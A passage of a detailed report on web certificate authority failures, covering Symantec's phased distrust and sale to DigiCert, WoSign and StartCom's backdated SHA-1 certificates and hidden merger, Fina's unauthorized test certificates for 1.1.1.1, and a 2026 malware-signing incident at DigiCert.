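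Another participant suggested a compromise in which Mozilla could relax the earlier deadline if Symantec published all its certificates from before June 2016 in CT logs, and reimpose it if anyone found that any were missing. This would have dealt with the hidden certificates directly, but Mozilla did not adopt it. On August 1 Markham announced that Firefox would follow Google's dates to within a few weeks. He wrote that Mozilla would have preferred to act sooner but thought a common timetable was more useful. He added that a sale of Symantec's roots would not be a reason to renegotiate.

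Eric Mill accused Symantec of using "hardball tactics" to win better terms. In July, Symantec had urged customers to replace their older certificates before August 8 because Chrome might begin to distrust them. According to Mill, Google's draft gave August 8 as the date by which Symantec should issue from the new systems, and Chrome would not have rejected any old certificates until August 31. He suspected that Symantec wanted to alarm its customers to strengthen its argument that distrust would disrupt the internet. He had no direct evidence of a motive and acknowledged that Symantec might just have been disorganized.

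### Why removal took so long

In 2015, Google had announced CNNIC's removal 12 days after learning of the false certificates. Chrome 70 came 21 months after Ayer's report. Symantec's removal took longer mainly because Symantec was much larger. CNNIC had several hundred certificates, while Symantec's brands accounted for more than 30 percent of all valid certificates in January 2015. That share had fallen by 2017, but Symantec still accounted for 42 percent of certificate checks in Firefox, according to Mozilla's usage data.

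The first percentage gives each certificate equal weight, however few people visit the site, while the second counts certificate checks, so a popular site adds to it every time a user connects. Google cautioned that the second figure considerably overstated the likely disruption, because many busy sites replaced their certificates automatically or used short-lived ones. Even so, if Chrome had rejected Symantec's certificates overnight, most users would probably have seen error pages the same day.

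Google gave several reasons to avoid this. Users who see many warnings learn to ignore them and are then easier to deceive when a warning is genuine. If only one browser rejects a site, people tend to blame the browser. Some site owners also had few alternatives, because Symantec's brands included some of the oldest CAs, and older devices that recognized their roots might not recognize a competitor's.

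Scheduling concerns added more months to the timeline. Google rejected October 2017 for the first stage because site owners would have had too little notice. December and January fell in the period when many companies forbid changes to their systems, and preparations for the next version were close to the new year. Gaynor found this unconvincing because a company with a freeze in December could replace its certificates in November.

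David Ross, who also wanted faster action, recalled that browsers had cut off DigiNotar abruptly in 2011 and "the world did not end". Bohm answered that DigiNotar had served mainly one country. Cutting off Symantec would indeed have caused far more disruption, but any bad certificates still in use also exposed far more people. A large CA's mistakes can therefore endanger more users than a small CA's, and browsers take longer to remove it. Browser makers cannot easily avoid this problem by acting sooner, but they can prepare by shortening certificates' lifetimes, as Google tried to do in March.

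### The sale to DigiCert and the two stages of distrust

Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor, to run the new systems. It then decided to sell DigiCert its certificate business instead of rebuilding its own systems. TechTarget dates the acquisition to August 2017, but Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), published on September 11, still described the sale as an intention, so the companies probably announced it in August.

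Customers could keep buying the familiar brands, but DigiCert now controlled issuance. DigiCert could reuse information that Symantec had gathered about applicants, but Chrome would accept certificates based on that information for no more than 13 months. Anyone who bought a certificate from the old systems before December 1 would have to replace it before Chrome 70.

Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), posted on April 4, warned site owners that certificates issued before June 2016 would stop working in Chrome 66 and that some users might already be affected. Chrome 66 and 70 came out as planned in April and October 2018. Mozilla had scheduled the same two steps for Firefox 60 in May and Firefox 63 in October. It kept to the first date but postponed the second step to Firefox 64, in December, because too many sites were still using the old certificates despite more than a year's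 notice.

Google exempted a few audited subordinate CAs under Symantec's roots that other companies ran independently. Symantec had told Mozilla in 2017 that the only companies that still had such CAs were Apple and Google itself.

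## WoSign and StartCom, 2016: certificates given false dates to evade a ban

WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an insecure algorithm, after an industry ban took effect on January 1, 2016. It gave them start dates in December 2015, so browsers treated them as older than the ban. WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling Mozilla, and StartCom signed two of the backdated certificates. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) says representatives of both companies denied the backdating and the purchase until there was enough evidence to prove both.

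WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, had complained in 2015 that browser makers were treating CNNIC unfairly. He later admitted approving the StartCom certificates. Wang ran the CA, unlike the testers, validation staff and partner's managers who bypassed the controls at Symantec and CrossCert.

### Why a false start date defeats the ban

A CA signs a hash of a certificate's text rather than the text itself. If an attacker can construct two certificates with the same hash, the CA's signature on one is also valid for the other. The hash function SHA-1 had become too weak to prevent this, and CAs were replacing it with SHA-256. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum banned new SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2016. Some customers were not ready, because old payment terminals and early versions of Windows XP could not read SHA-256 certificates.

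SHA-1 certificates issued before the ban could stay in use, and browsers relied on the start date to tell old ones from new ones. A CA can falsify that date, as the CNNIC debate had made clear. Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, explains that no cryptographic rule ties the date to the time of signing. A browser would therefore accept a SHA-1 certificate signed in January 2016 but dated December 2015.

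The false date also hides the breach from auditors and from anyone reading the CT logs. At first, this may have mattered more to WoSign than getting past browser checks, since Firefox did not enforce the deadline for public CAs until August 2016. Mozilla's policy did not forbid backdating itself. Mozilla listed it as a problematic practice, which it tolerated for small technical adjustments but not for avoiding a deadline.

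### How the investigation began

On June 30, 2016, the security company Computest reported a flaw in StartEncrypt, a StartCom service that issued certificates automatically. A researcher had obtained two SHA-1 certificates dated December 20, 2015, by changing one number in a request. WoSign had actually signed them in June 2016. In an early reply in Mozilla's bug tracker, Wang said that WoSign had issued only those two test certificates and had deleted the unused setting.

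A complaint unrelated to the false dates led to a wider inquiry into WoSign. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, reports that GitHub's security team told Google on August 17, 2016, that WoSign had issued an unauthorized certificate for one of GitHub's domains. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* traces the certificate to June 2015, when Stephen Schrauger, a customer, discovered that WoSign's free service let applicants add any domain to an order after the domain check. He controlled only his own pages on GitHub, but he received a certificate for github.com.

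WoSign revoked the GitHub certificates the next day because "github" was on its list of sensitive names. It did not look for other victims, and an upgrade incidentally fixed the flaw two months later. WoSign eventually counted 33 certificates from this flaw and a related one. Both were software flaws that outsiders could exploit, so they are little evidence of insiders' intentions, but they prompted Google, Mozilla and volunteers to examine WoSign's other certificates.

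### 62 certificates dated on one Sunday

Thijs Alkemade of Computest did much of the analysis. He and Mozilla's investigators looked for the recognizable patterns left by the templates that a CA's software uses to fill in certificates. One WoSign template for SHA-1 certificates always set the same expiry time, midnight in China at the end of December 29, 2016. The investigators found 939 certificates made with it.

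Almost all the certificates had start times during office hours on Chinese working days, with a dip at lunch, so staff were evidently approving these orders by hand. But 62 were dated December 20, 2015, a Sunday when WoSign's offices should have been closed, and their start times were scattered across all 24 hours. No certificates were dated on any other non-working Sunday. Mozilla thought it much more likely that WoSign had created the 62 later and backdated them than that its staff had worked around the clock that day.

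Six of the 62 provided firmer evidence because they were EV certificates with embedded timestamps from CT logs, which a CA must obtain before it signs the final certificate. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. Of the 898 EV certificates WoSign had issued with such timestamps, only these six had a gap of more than 51 hours.

Three of the six timestamps were from January 2016, which proves that WoSign signed those certificates after the ban. The other three were from December 31, when SHA-1 was still allowed. They were within ten minutes of each other, but the start times on their certificates were more than eight hours apart, so WoSign's software was probably setting a false time of day as well as a false date.

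The evidence for the remaining certificates was circumstantial. Many had a SHA-256 counterpart issued for the same domain in 2016, and Mozilla suggested that WoSign might have made both at once. If so, one pair would mean that backdating continued until June. In *WoSign and StartCom*, the discussion opened by Markham (2016), Andrew Ayer pointed out that the certificates in that pair had different public keys, so they matched less closely than Mozilla had written. Markham corrected the wording and said that using the pairs to estimate how long backdating had lasted was only conjecture.

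### WoSign's explanation

WoSign (2016) responded in a report dated September 16. After reviewing a list of 64 suspicious certificates one by one, it conceded that it had misissued eight, all because of software bugs. Two were the ones Computest had obtained. The other six were the EV certificates, which WoSign said customers had ordered before the deadline. By its account, its system had prepared them, then stopped because payments or documents were missing. When the orders resumed in January, the system switched to SHA-256 but mistakenly sent the old versions to the logs too.

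WoSign considered the other 56 valid. It said nine were ordinary certificates from the last days of 2015 and 47 came from normal orders by customers who later requested SHA-256 certificates, which would explain the pairs. It also quoted a December 30, 2015, email in which Wang told staff that the system could not issue SHA-1 certificates after that day, "NO EXCEPTION!"

Parts of WoSign's explanation are plausible, since customers do return for newer certificates and an interrupted order could leave an old date on a certificate. But interrupted orders would normally have carried various dates, and WoSign did not explain why so many fell on one Sunday. Mozilla did not accuse WoSign of giving backdated certificates to people who did not own the domains, so the danger came from keeping SHA-1 in use. WoSign said it did not switch off SHA-1 signing throughout its systems until July 2, 2016, six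 months after Wang's email.

### The hidden purchase of StartCom

StartCom had been in the root stores for years, and its representative Eddy Nigg had argued for a strict reading of Mozilla's policy in the Trustwave debate. On September 9, 2016, *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) reported Mozilla's finding that WoSign had acquired all of StartCom by November 1, 2015, through intermediary companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's policy required CAs to disclose a change of ownership.

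Wang replied that the transaction was not finished and that WoSign would announce it soon. Ten days later, WoSign issued a press release in which it called the deal an "equity investment" and said the two companies were managed independently. Mozilla had a Hebrew-speaking lawyer check the Israeli company records, which showed that WoSign owned all of StartCom. Wang was also StartCom's sole director.

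StartCom's certificates also contradicted the claim of independence. WoSign gave its certificates serial numbers of 32 hexadecimal digits, and in recent certificates the first digit was always between 1 and 6. The code WoSign showed Mozilla would not have produced this pattern, and nobody explained it. StartCom closed its website for an upgrade from December 18 to 22, 2015, and then began issuing certificates whose serial numbers had the same pattern. Its quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. While the site was closed, StartCom issued three EV certificates in WoSign's name for Wang's personal blog.

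Buying another CA is legal, and hiding the purchase did not by itself endanger any website. But the secrecy prevented root programs from asking whether StartCom had adopted WoSign's practices along with its systems.

### A backdated certificate approved by the chief executive

The strongest evidence of a management decision concerned Tyro, an Australian payment processor. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate, supplied by the Symantec brand GeoTrust, was due to expire on June 7, 2016. GeoTrust issued a SHA-256 replacement on May 24. A message to Tyro's merchants, posted on a newsagents' blog on June 2, warned that the new certificate would not work with older versions of Windows XP.

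On June 8 a SHA-1 certificate for Tyro's domain, signed by StartCom, appeared in a CT log. Its start date was December 20, 2015, when StartCom's website was closed. This certificate and a second one, for Tyro's test domain, combined StartCom's old intermediate CA with WoSign's serial numbers and fixed expiry date. Mozilla knew of no other StartCom certificates that did this. If the date had been genuine, Tyro would have bought its certificates half a year early from a company it had never used before, then waited until its old certificate expired to use them. Rob Stradling of Comodo added that Tyro would hardly have warned its merchants if it already had a SHA-1 certificate that worked.

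Such customers could get SHA-1 certificates legitimately if browser makers granted an exception. In February 2016 the payment processor WorldPay asked for eight, and browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them. Wang had attended the CA/Browser Forum meeting where members discussed the request, so he had reason to know that a CA needed permission. This makes the Tyro certificates hard to compare with Symantec's own accidental SHA-1 errors.

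On October 7 WoSign published a revised report, which Markham (2016) summarized for Mozilla's mailing list in *WoSign*. WoSign admitted to 64 backdated certificates, probably the 62 dated on the Sunday plus Tyro's two. An earlier entry in Mozilla's list of issues had estimated 67. WoSign said it had issued some of them intentionally, through a pathway built for backdating, and that bugs had triggered the same pathway for others. Wang is known to have approved only the Tyro certificates. Markham does not say who approved the rest or who ordered the pathway.

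### Why a second approver would not have helped

Two-person control works only if the second person can refuse. At both WoSign and StartCom, a second employee asked to approve a Tyro certificate would have answered to Wang. The employees who used the backdating option may not have thought they were breaking any rule, since the company's own software offered it. When Ryan Sleevi compared WoSign's explanation with Symantec's story of rogue employees, Markham replied that "the employee in question set the policies".

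Internal records are also a weak safeguard against misconduct by management. When asked which certificates had passed through another faulty domain check, WoSign gave Mozilla a list of 72. A customer whose certificate was missing from the list came forward, and Wang admitted that the system had not recorded the information needed for a complete list.

WoSign could not alter the evidence that exposed the backdating. Log operators set the timestamps on the six EV certificates, and public archives held the other certificates. If every certificate had carried such timestamps, anyone could have spotted a backdated one by comparing its timestamps with its start date, without looking for patterns around weekends and lunch breaks. In July 2016, WoSign promised to include the timestamps in all its certificates from then on, and said browsers could distrust any that lacked them.

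### A cutoff date for a CA that falsified dates

WoSign offered to limit its certificates to the Chinese market before the backdating evidence came up. Mozilla refused because its users in China deserved CAs as trustworthy as anyone else's. In *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016), Kathleen Wilson wrote that WoSign had intentionally bent the rules and continued the deception when Mozilla asked about it directly. She proposed a response similar to the one CNNIC had received.

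On October 24 Mozilla announced that, from version 51, Firefox would reject certificates from either company with a start date after October 21, 2016. It also blocked the known backdated certificates. The cutoff relied on start dates written by a CA that had just admitted falsifying dates. Mozilla acknowledged this and threatened to remove all the companies' roots immediately and permanently if anyone discovered more backdating. For CNNIC, Mozilla had also used a list of older certificates to enforce the cutoff, but Wilson said WoSign and StartCom had too many certificates for that.

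Google used the same date but checked older certificates more strictly. Chrome 56 accepted them only if they met its CT policy or belonged to sites on a limited list of known customers. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) describes how the company shrank the list over several versions and removed it in Chrome 61. SecurityWeek expected that version in mid-September 2017.

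Apple had acted before either of them. It had no WoSign root in its store, but Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS* explains that its products trusted a WoSign intermediate because StartCom and Comodo had cross-signed it. Apple stopped trusting that intermediate for certificates issued after September 19, 2016. The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign* noted that a backdated certificate still worked on Apple devices through another StartCom cross-signature. From December 1, Apple rejected new certificates under all WoSign and StartCom roots. Microsoft (2017) took longest, announcing in August 2017 that Windows 10 would remove both companies' certificates and citing backdating among its reasons.

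### The ban on an auditor

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor. Markham described the ban as permanent and worldwide, but limited to the Hong Kong branch.

Mozilla based it on failures other than the backdating. In April 2015 Google had found that most or all of WoSign's certificates had missing or incorrect policy identifiers, and that some (15,211, by WoSign's count) contained an advertisement. Google thought a competent auditor should have noticed many of these faults. In 2016 a screenshot in one of WoSign's reports showed a validation server running a program from December 2011, although the audit criteria required security patches within six months.

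WoSign argued that some of its other bugs were too technical for auditors to find. Mozilla answered that a CA must disclose its problems to its auditor. An auditor would also have had trouble detecting the backdating, because each certificate appeared to date from a period when SHA-1 was still allowed. The auditor would have had to compare the certificates with orders, payments or log timestamps. Mozilla's ban on WoSign's auditor gave other auditors a reason to look harder, since CAs would not hire an auditor whose reports Mozilla rejects. But even a more careful auditor could not have checked records that management had withheld.

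### New managers and the attempts to return

Qihoo 360, the Chinese security company that controlled WoSign, promised to remove Wang as chief executive and to separate the two CAs. Qihoo's chief security officer, Xiaosheng Tan, would chair StartCom, with Inigo Barreira as chief executive. Markham believed StartCom had been reasonably well run before the purchase and might recover if it shared nothing with WoSign. Sleevi objected that a company could then misissue certificates through one subsidiary, give it up when caught, and carry on through another with the same staff and systems.

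Mozilla applied the same cutoff to WoSign and StartCom but allowed StartCom to reapply sooner if it could prove that WoSign controlled neither its people nor its code. WoSign had to wait until June 2017. Both companies needed new roots, a security audit, log timestamps in every certificate and a written rule against backdating by more than a day. Ayer supported requiring new roots because the old ones might have signed bad certificates that nobody had found. Peter Kurrasch, another participant, thought new roots could not fix what he saw as a rogue operator.

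WoSign told Mozilla that it had discarded its old system, written new code and moved to servers hosted by Qihoo 360. In July 2017, participants on Mozilla's list complained that WoSign had not published the full security audit. One participant noticed Wang's name at the end of the document and asked what his job was now.

StartCom applied in 2017 to have new root certificates accepted but did not regain Mozilla's trust. That November it announced that it would close and stop issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

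## Fina, 2024 to 2025: test certificates for a public DNS service

Fina (Financijska agencija), a Croatian financial agency that also runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at that address and had not authorized any of them. Fina's staff made them while testing its production system, much as Symantec's testers had made certificates for google.com. Fina submitted the certificates to the public CT logs, but nobody raised a public alarm until about 18 months after the first one was issued.

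### What an attacker could do with a certificate for 1.1.1.1

A DNS resolver finds the IP address for a domain name. Ordinary DNS messages are unencrypted, so anyone along the way can read or change them. In encrypted versions of DNS, the resolver first proves its identity with a certificate. A device can't look up its resolver's name before it has reached a resolver, so it connects to a fixed address such as 1.1.1.1, and the certificate has to contain that address.

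An impostor with a certificate for 1.1.1.1 could see which sites a victim looked up and send back false addresses. A false address can send the victim's browser to the impostor's server, but that server then needs another false certificate, for the bank or webmail site the victim asked for. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) therefore overstated the danger when it warned that the impostor would also control the victim's secure web sessions and could steal logins.

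The impostor would also have needed the private key and a way to intercept the traffic of people whose software trusted Fina. Most browser users were safe because Chrome and Firefox have their own root stores and usually identify the resolver by the name cloudflare-dns.com, as Unmitigated Risk noted. The risk was mainly to Windows programs that connected to the resolver by its IP address. About 60 percent of queries to 1.1.1.1 arrive unencrypted, according to Cloudflare, and an attacker can tamper with those without a certificate.

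Cloudflare searched past routing announcements for signs that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 and found none. But a Wi-Fi hotspot operator is already between the users and the resolver and could intercept traffic without diverting it. Cloudflare said it had no reliable way to detect that kind of interception, so the lack of evidence of an attack is only partly reassuring.

### 144 days of valid certificates

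Each certificate had a lifetime of one year, but Fina revoked most of them much sooner. It revoked the first, issued on February 18, 2024, after 33 minutes, and four others within five minutes. It revoked another four after 19 to 42 days. The remaining three, issued in May, July and August 2025, were still valid when the case became public. Based on Cloudflare's timeline, at least one certificate was valid for a total of about 144 days, 42 starting in late September 2024 and 102 starting in late May 2025.

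Fina dates its discovery of the problem to September 4, 2025, and the earlier revocations don't show that it had noticed anything wrong before then. On July 18 of that year, someone at Fina revoked one certificate for 1.1.1.1, issued a second four minutes later, revoked that too, and issued a third, which stayed valid until September. This looks like a test of issuing and revoking certificates that ended without the last one being revoked. Fina later admitted that it had set no deadline for revoking test certificates. Three of the twelve certificates were issued around 1 a.m. on a Sunday in Croatia, which would fit tests after maintenance work, though Fina did not explain the timing.

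On September 1, 2025, someone raised the matter on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to Mozilla's policy mailing list, identified the three valid certificates. Cloudflare alerted Fina and Microsoft soon after noon UTC that day, and Fina revoked all three certificates the next morning, about 18 hours later and within the 24 hours that the rules allow.

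Fina marked the revocations "cessation of operation", a code for when the holder has lost the right to a name or address. Christopher Kunz, who followed the case closely, pointed out that Cloudflare had not stopped using 1.1.1.1, and that the rules provide another code for certificates whose domain or address check was unreliable. The choice of code may soon matter more because, according to CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Mozilla was working on using these codes to separate security problems, such as unauthorized issuance, from routine revocations. A CA that uses a routine code for a serious mistake would undermine that separation.

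### A written exception for test certificates

Fina reported the incident on Mozilla's Bugzilla on September 4. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic wrote for Fina that its staff had followed the CA's practice statement, which since June 2019 had allowed them to issue certificates for testing the production system. Fina treated a certificate as a test if the domain name in it began with "test", and Fina's procedure did not specify which IP addresses staff could enter.

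Fina said it had included the address by mistake. A single slip can't explain twelve certificates in 18 months, so staff probably typed 1.1.1.1 out of habit or had saved it in a template. Cloudflare has long complained that people use the address as a placeholder in labs and documentation. Kunz also found a thirteenth certificate, for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle. This makes it even more likely that staff were using placeholder addresses.

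The certificates' other contents also suggest testing rather than spying. They covered unregistered domains such as test1.hr, and one that Cloudflare published named an invented company, TEST D.D. Someone planning to spy on users of Cloudflare's service would have had little reason to add such conspicuous names or to put the certificates in public logs.

Peter Cooper Jr., a participant in the Bugzilla discussion, asked how Fina's practice statement could allow these certificates while also committing Fina to follow the Baseline Requirements. Perincic replied that Fina had based the clause on a European standard for CAs that provides for test certificates. Fina still needed Cloudflare's permission to use its address in a test certificate.

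It remains unclear who, if anyone, had to approve a test certificate. Ben Wilson of Mozilla asked Fina to describe its earlier approval steps, its choice of names and its handling of keys. About two months later, Fina responded with a table of corrective measures that did not describe the old process. One measure requires an application and its approval before any certificate may contain a name or address, so Fina may have required neither for its earlier tests.

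Fina blamed poor training and high turnover among the staff who wrote its procedures. It also said that its regular internal reviews had covered a sample of customers' certificates, but that the sample had mistakenly left out the test certificates. Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the subordinate CA involved, so Fina could easily have reviewed them all.

Fina did not lint its certificates either. Perincic explained that the CA's software could release a precertificate for testing only after signing it, while Fina understood the rules to require a test before signing. Fina therefore issued certificates without any automated test while it planned a new system. A linter would have accepted the address 1.1.1.1 but should have rejected the certificates that also contained bare names such as "test6". Other people soon found more faulty Fina certificates in public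 databases, including some for private network addresses and some with spaces in the domain name. Fina had not revoked those by September 19.

In December 2025 Fina began linting precertificates after signing them. It said it would revoke any that failed and keep them out of the CT logs. This keeps Fina from issuing a faulty final certificate, but it also hides the misissued precertificate from outsiders.

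### Logs that nobody was watching

Cloudflare operates CT logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about new certificates for their domains, but it missed all twelve certificates for its own IP address. It admitted to three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts for IP addresses. Even if it had, staff might have missed the certificates, because Cloudflare had not filtered its alerts well enough and staff could not keep up with the number of certificates issued for its many names. Because of the noise, Cloudflare had also left alerts switched off for some of its domains.

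Cloudflare received reports about the certificates through its vulnerability program on September 2 and 3, but its staff mishandled both. The company declared an incident only after its team saw the report on the public mailing list, more than two days after the Hacker News post.

Other people could also have found Fina's certificates by searching for the word "test", the kind of search that had exposed CrossCert. The certificates combined Cloudflare's well-known address with unregistered Croatian domains, which should have prompted questions. Microsoft had a particular reason to look because its users were exposed. Unmitigated Risk argued that the company should automatically monitor the logs for misuse by the CAs it trusts. Monitoring a CA with about 200 certificates would not take much work.

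Cloudflare called the detection lucky, since most DNS software would have accepted the certificates even if they had not been logged. Fina seems to have regarded logging as part of the problem. It told Cloudflare that staff had entered the addresses incorrectly and that "as such they were published" in the logs. Cloudflare answered that publishing test certificates is correct and that the error was signing them. Fina also had 33 valid certificates for payment services that it had not logged, so even a complete search of the logs would have missed them.

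Shorter certificate lifetimes would also have helped. Unmitigated Risk noted that Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit CA, limits its certificates for IP addresses to about six days. With that limit, Fina's twelve certificates would have worked for about 42 days instead of 144.

### The claim that Fina had destroyed the keys

Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them immediately, before revoking the certificates. Cloudflare had no way to verify this and assumed that an attacker might have a key.

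Symantec had made a similar claim in 2015, but it described a tool that held the keys only in memory. Fina described no tool and published no record of the destruction. It revoked one certificate 59 seconds after the start of its validity, so it would have had to destroy that key within a minute, which an automated test could do. But Fina never specifically answered Ben Wilson's question about how it handled the keys, and nobody outside the company can tell whether an employee could have copied one first.

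Stephan Verbücheln, another participant in the Bugzilla discussion, wanted Fina to revoke the certificates with the reason code "key compromise", because somebody other than Cloudflare had held keys for Cloudflare's address. Matthew McPherrin objected that this code is for a customer's key that has leaked or is weak, and that Cloudflare had never been Fina's customer. McPherrin's reading fits the definition better, but Verbücheln was right about the danger, which existed from the moment the certificates were issued, whether or not anyone stole a key.

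### Why Windows trusted Fina and Firefox did not

Microsoft's root store and the European Union's list of approved trust services both included Fina. Chrome, Android, Apple's products and Firefox did not trust it by default. A program that relied on Microsoft's root store could therefore accept an unauthorized certificate that Firefox would reject on the same computer.

Fina had applied to join Mozilla's root store years earlier. According to *Add Fina Root CA certificate*, a request opened by pma, Mozilla repeatedly had to wait for documents. Fina's audit statements did not properly identify the period and the CA certificates they covered. Mozilla also asked for test results from linting tools and for a self-assessment that took years to arrive. Eventually, it asked why Fina's value to users would justify the risk.

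Fina stayed out of Mozilla's root store because it never completed the application, not because Mozilla had discovered the test certificates. But Mozilla's demands covered some of the weaknesses that emerged in 2025, particularly the lack of linting, and a CA that struggles to document its controls may also struggle to operate them.

Microsoft requires a CA to offer "broad value to Windows customers and the internet community", and Unmitigated Risk argued that Fina clearly did not. Visitors using Chrome, Firefox or an iPhone would have seen warnings on a public website that used only a Fina certificate, so most sites needed a different CA. Trusting Fina therefore brought Windows users little benefit, though a small national CA may be important to public bodies in its own country, and it created a risk for any address on the internet.

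The EU listing did lead to some outside scrutiny. On September 16, 2025, Croatia's supervisory body asked Fina to get a new audit as soon as possible from a firm that had never audited it. Fina hired TayllorCox of Prague, which inspected Fina's premises in January 2026 and delivered its report on February 10. Fina sent the report to the regulator and told Microsoft where to find the auditor's public letter.

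### What Microsoft did about Fina

About nine hours after Cloudflare's first message, and before Fina had revoked the certificates, Microsoft replied that it was blocking the ones Cloudflare had identified. It did this through the list of disallowed certificates that it distributes for Windows. Microsoft (2024) had blocked a single certificate in the same way the previous December. But as with MCS's certificate in 2015, blocking particular certificates left the CA free to sign others.

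Microsoft is not known to have removed or restricted Fina's root since then. Instead of removing the root immediately, Microsoft could distrust only certificates issued after a set date, as it had done with several roots of another CA, Entrust, using a cutoff of April 16, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). In June 2026, the latest notice on Microsoft's public list of root store releases was still dated September 4, 2025, so the list does not show whether Microsoft made a later decision. Fina was still sending Microsoft audit documents in February 2026, which suggests it expected to stay in the program.

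### Microsoft's 2026 rules

Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements* already counted a misissued certificate as a security incident. In March 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) proposed that CAs report every incident, including minor ones, publicly on Bugzilla from April 1. They could still email confidential details to Microsoft. From July 1, new root certificates would last at most ten years, and a CA would need separate roots for websites, email and software. Microsoft had begun revising its rules before the Fina case. CA/Browser Forum minutes from June 2025 describe an "end-to-end policy refresh".

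Public reports would not have shortened the 18 months before the alarm, because Fina did not know it had anything to report. Fina filed a public report the day after Cloudflare's warning, even without Microsoft's new rule. The rule could still help Microsoft insist on proper answers. The reporting guidelines give a CA seven days to respond to a question, but Fina took months to answer some questions. In March 2026 a participant reminded Fina that it owed weekly updates and had not submitted a closing report.

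Other root programs have focused on audits. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) requires CAs to obtain a detailed report on their controls and how the auditor tested them, for audit periods starting in July 2027 or later. Apple planned to require a similar report, which CAs would hand over on request. The managers of a database shared by the root programs also wanted audit statements to disclose how auditors choose their samples. Tim Crawford of the audit firm BDO objected that CAs' certificate populations differ too much. According to the CA/Browser Forum minutes, the managers agreed to withdraw the requirement until they could define it better. The Mozilla and Apple rules would not apply to Fina unless it joined their root stores.

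Microsoft's plans for CT are less definite. By June 2025, it had added a list of trusted logs to its monthly Windows update (Microsoft, 2025), but the list does not require CAs to use those logs. Goodley described a list of Microsoft-approved logs only as a "future addition", with details to follow in September 2026. If Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* is right, Chrome has gone further, and its root program changed logging from optional to compulsory for CAs on June 15, 2026. Fina is not in that program either.

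As of early October 2026, Microsoft is not known to have required the CAs in its store to log their certificates. If it did, outsiders could see certificates like the 33 that Fina issued for payment services. The twelve for 1.1.1.1 were already in the logs, so finding such certificates sooner depends on someone searching for them. Goodley's roadmap includes "ecosystem monitoring" in the second half of 2027, but her presentation does not explain what Microsoft would monitor.

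## DigiCert, 2026: an outsider working through support staff's access

In April 2026 criminals infected the computers of two support analysts at DigiCert, the CA that had bought Symantec's certificate business. Through the analysts' accounts they obtained certificates intended for DigiCert's customers, and they used some to sign malware. No evidence has emerged that either analyst knew what was happening. The criminals used a function that DigiCert had given its support staff, so they got the certificates without stealing a CA key or having to fool the staff who check applicants. A dishonest analyst could have used the same function to obtain them without infecting a computer.

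### What a code-signing certificate vouches for

The stolen certificates were for signing software. A publisher signs a program with its private key, and the certificate links the matching public key to the publisher's name. When a user opens the program, Windows can check that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it and that the certificate chains to a CA Microsoft trusts.

Unlike a website certificate, which names a domain, a code-signing certificate names a company. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, it identifies only the publisher of software, not a particular program. Whoever holds the private key can therefore sign any number of programs in the company's name without asking the CA again.

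A stolen code-signing certificate is also easier to exploit than a false website certificate, because the criminal does not have to intercept traffic, only persuade someone to open a file.

Criminals want the certificates mainly to get past SmartScreen, the Windows feature that stops unfamiliar programs from running. Aaron Walton (2026) writes in *Introducing CylindricalCanine* that a program signed with an EV certificate once avoided SmartScreen altogether. Microsoft has since changed SmartScreen so that files must build up trust over time. The EV certificates stolen from DigiCert were therefore less useful than they would have been a few years earlier, though they could still mislead security software that approves programs by publisher.

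### How a view of customer accounts became signing power

DigiCert described the theft in an incident report on Mozilla's Bugzilla, and *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes that report in detail. When a company orders an EV code-signing certificate, DigiCert checks the company and approves the order. The company then collects the certificate with an initialization code, which also activates the hardware token that will hold the private key.

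To help solve problems, support analysts could open a customer's account and see it as the customer would. That view included the initialization codes for orders that DigiCert had approved but the customer had not yet collected. Anyone with a code for an approved order could obtain the certificate. According to heise's *After malware attack*, the criminals also obtained the associated key material, so they could start signing without breaking into any customer's systems.

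DigiCert's support analysts were not responsible for issuing certificates, and a list of employees with signing power would probably have left them out. But their accounts could complete an issuance that other staff had approved. DigiCert admitted that its threat model had overlooked what someone who took over an analyst's account could do with these codes (The Hacker News, 2026).

DigiCert also protected the accounts with Okta FastPass, which ties a login to a particular device so that a stolen password won't work on another one. This didn't stop the criminals, because they were working from the analyst's own computer, in a session that DigiCert's systems already trusted.

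### Two infected computers, one of them overlooked

On April 2, someone posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. DigiCert's defenses blocked four attempts to deliver it, but a fifth infected an analyst's computer. DigiCert's security team found the infection the next day, contained it and concluded that the incident was over.

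The team had missed a second analyst's computer, which the criminals had infected in the same way at about the same time. It had not checked whether monitoring software was working on every computer that might have received the file. DigiCert received no warning from the second computer because the software there was either missing, according to NewMaxx, or misconfigured and cut off from its central server, according to Risky Bulletin's *DigiCert hacked with a malicious screensaver file*. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that DigiCert later clarified that the software was either absent or only partly configured on the affected systems.

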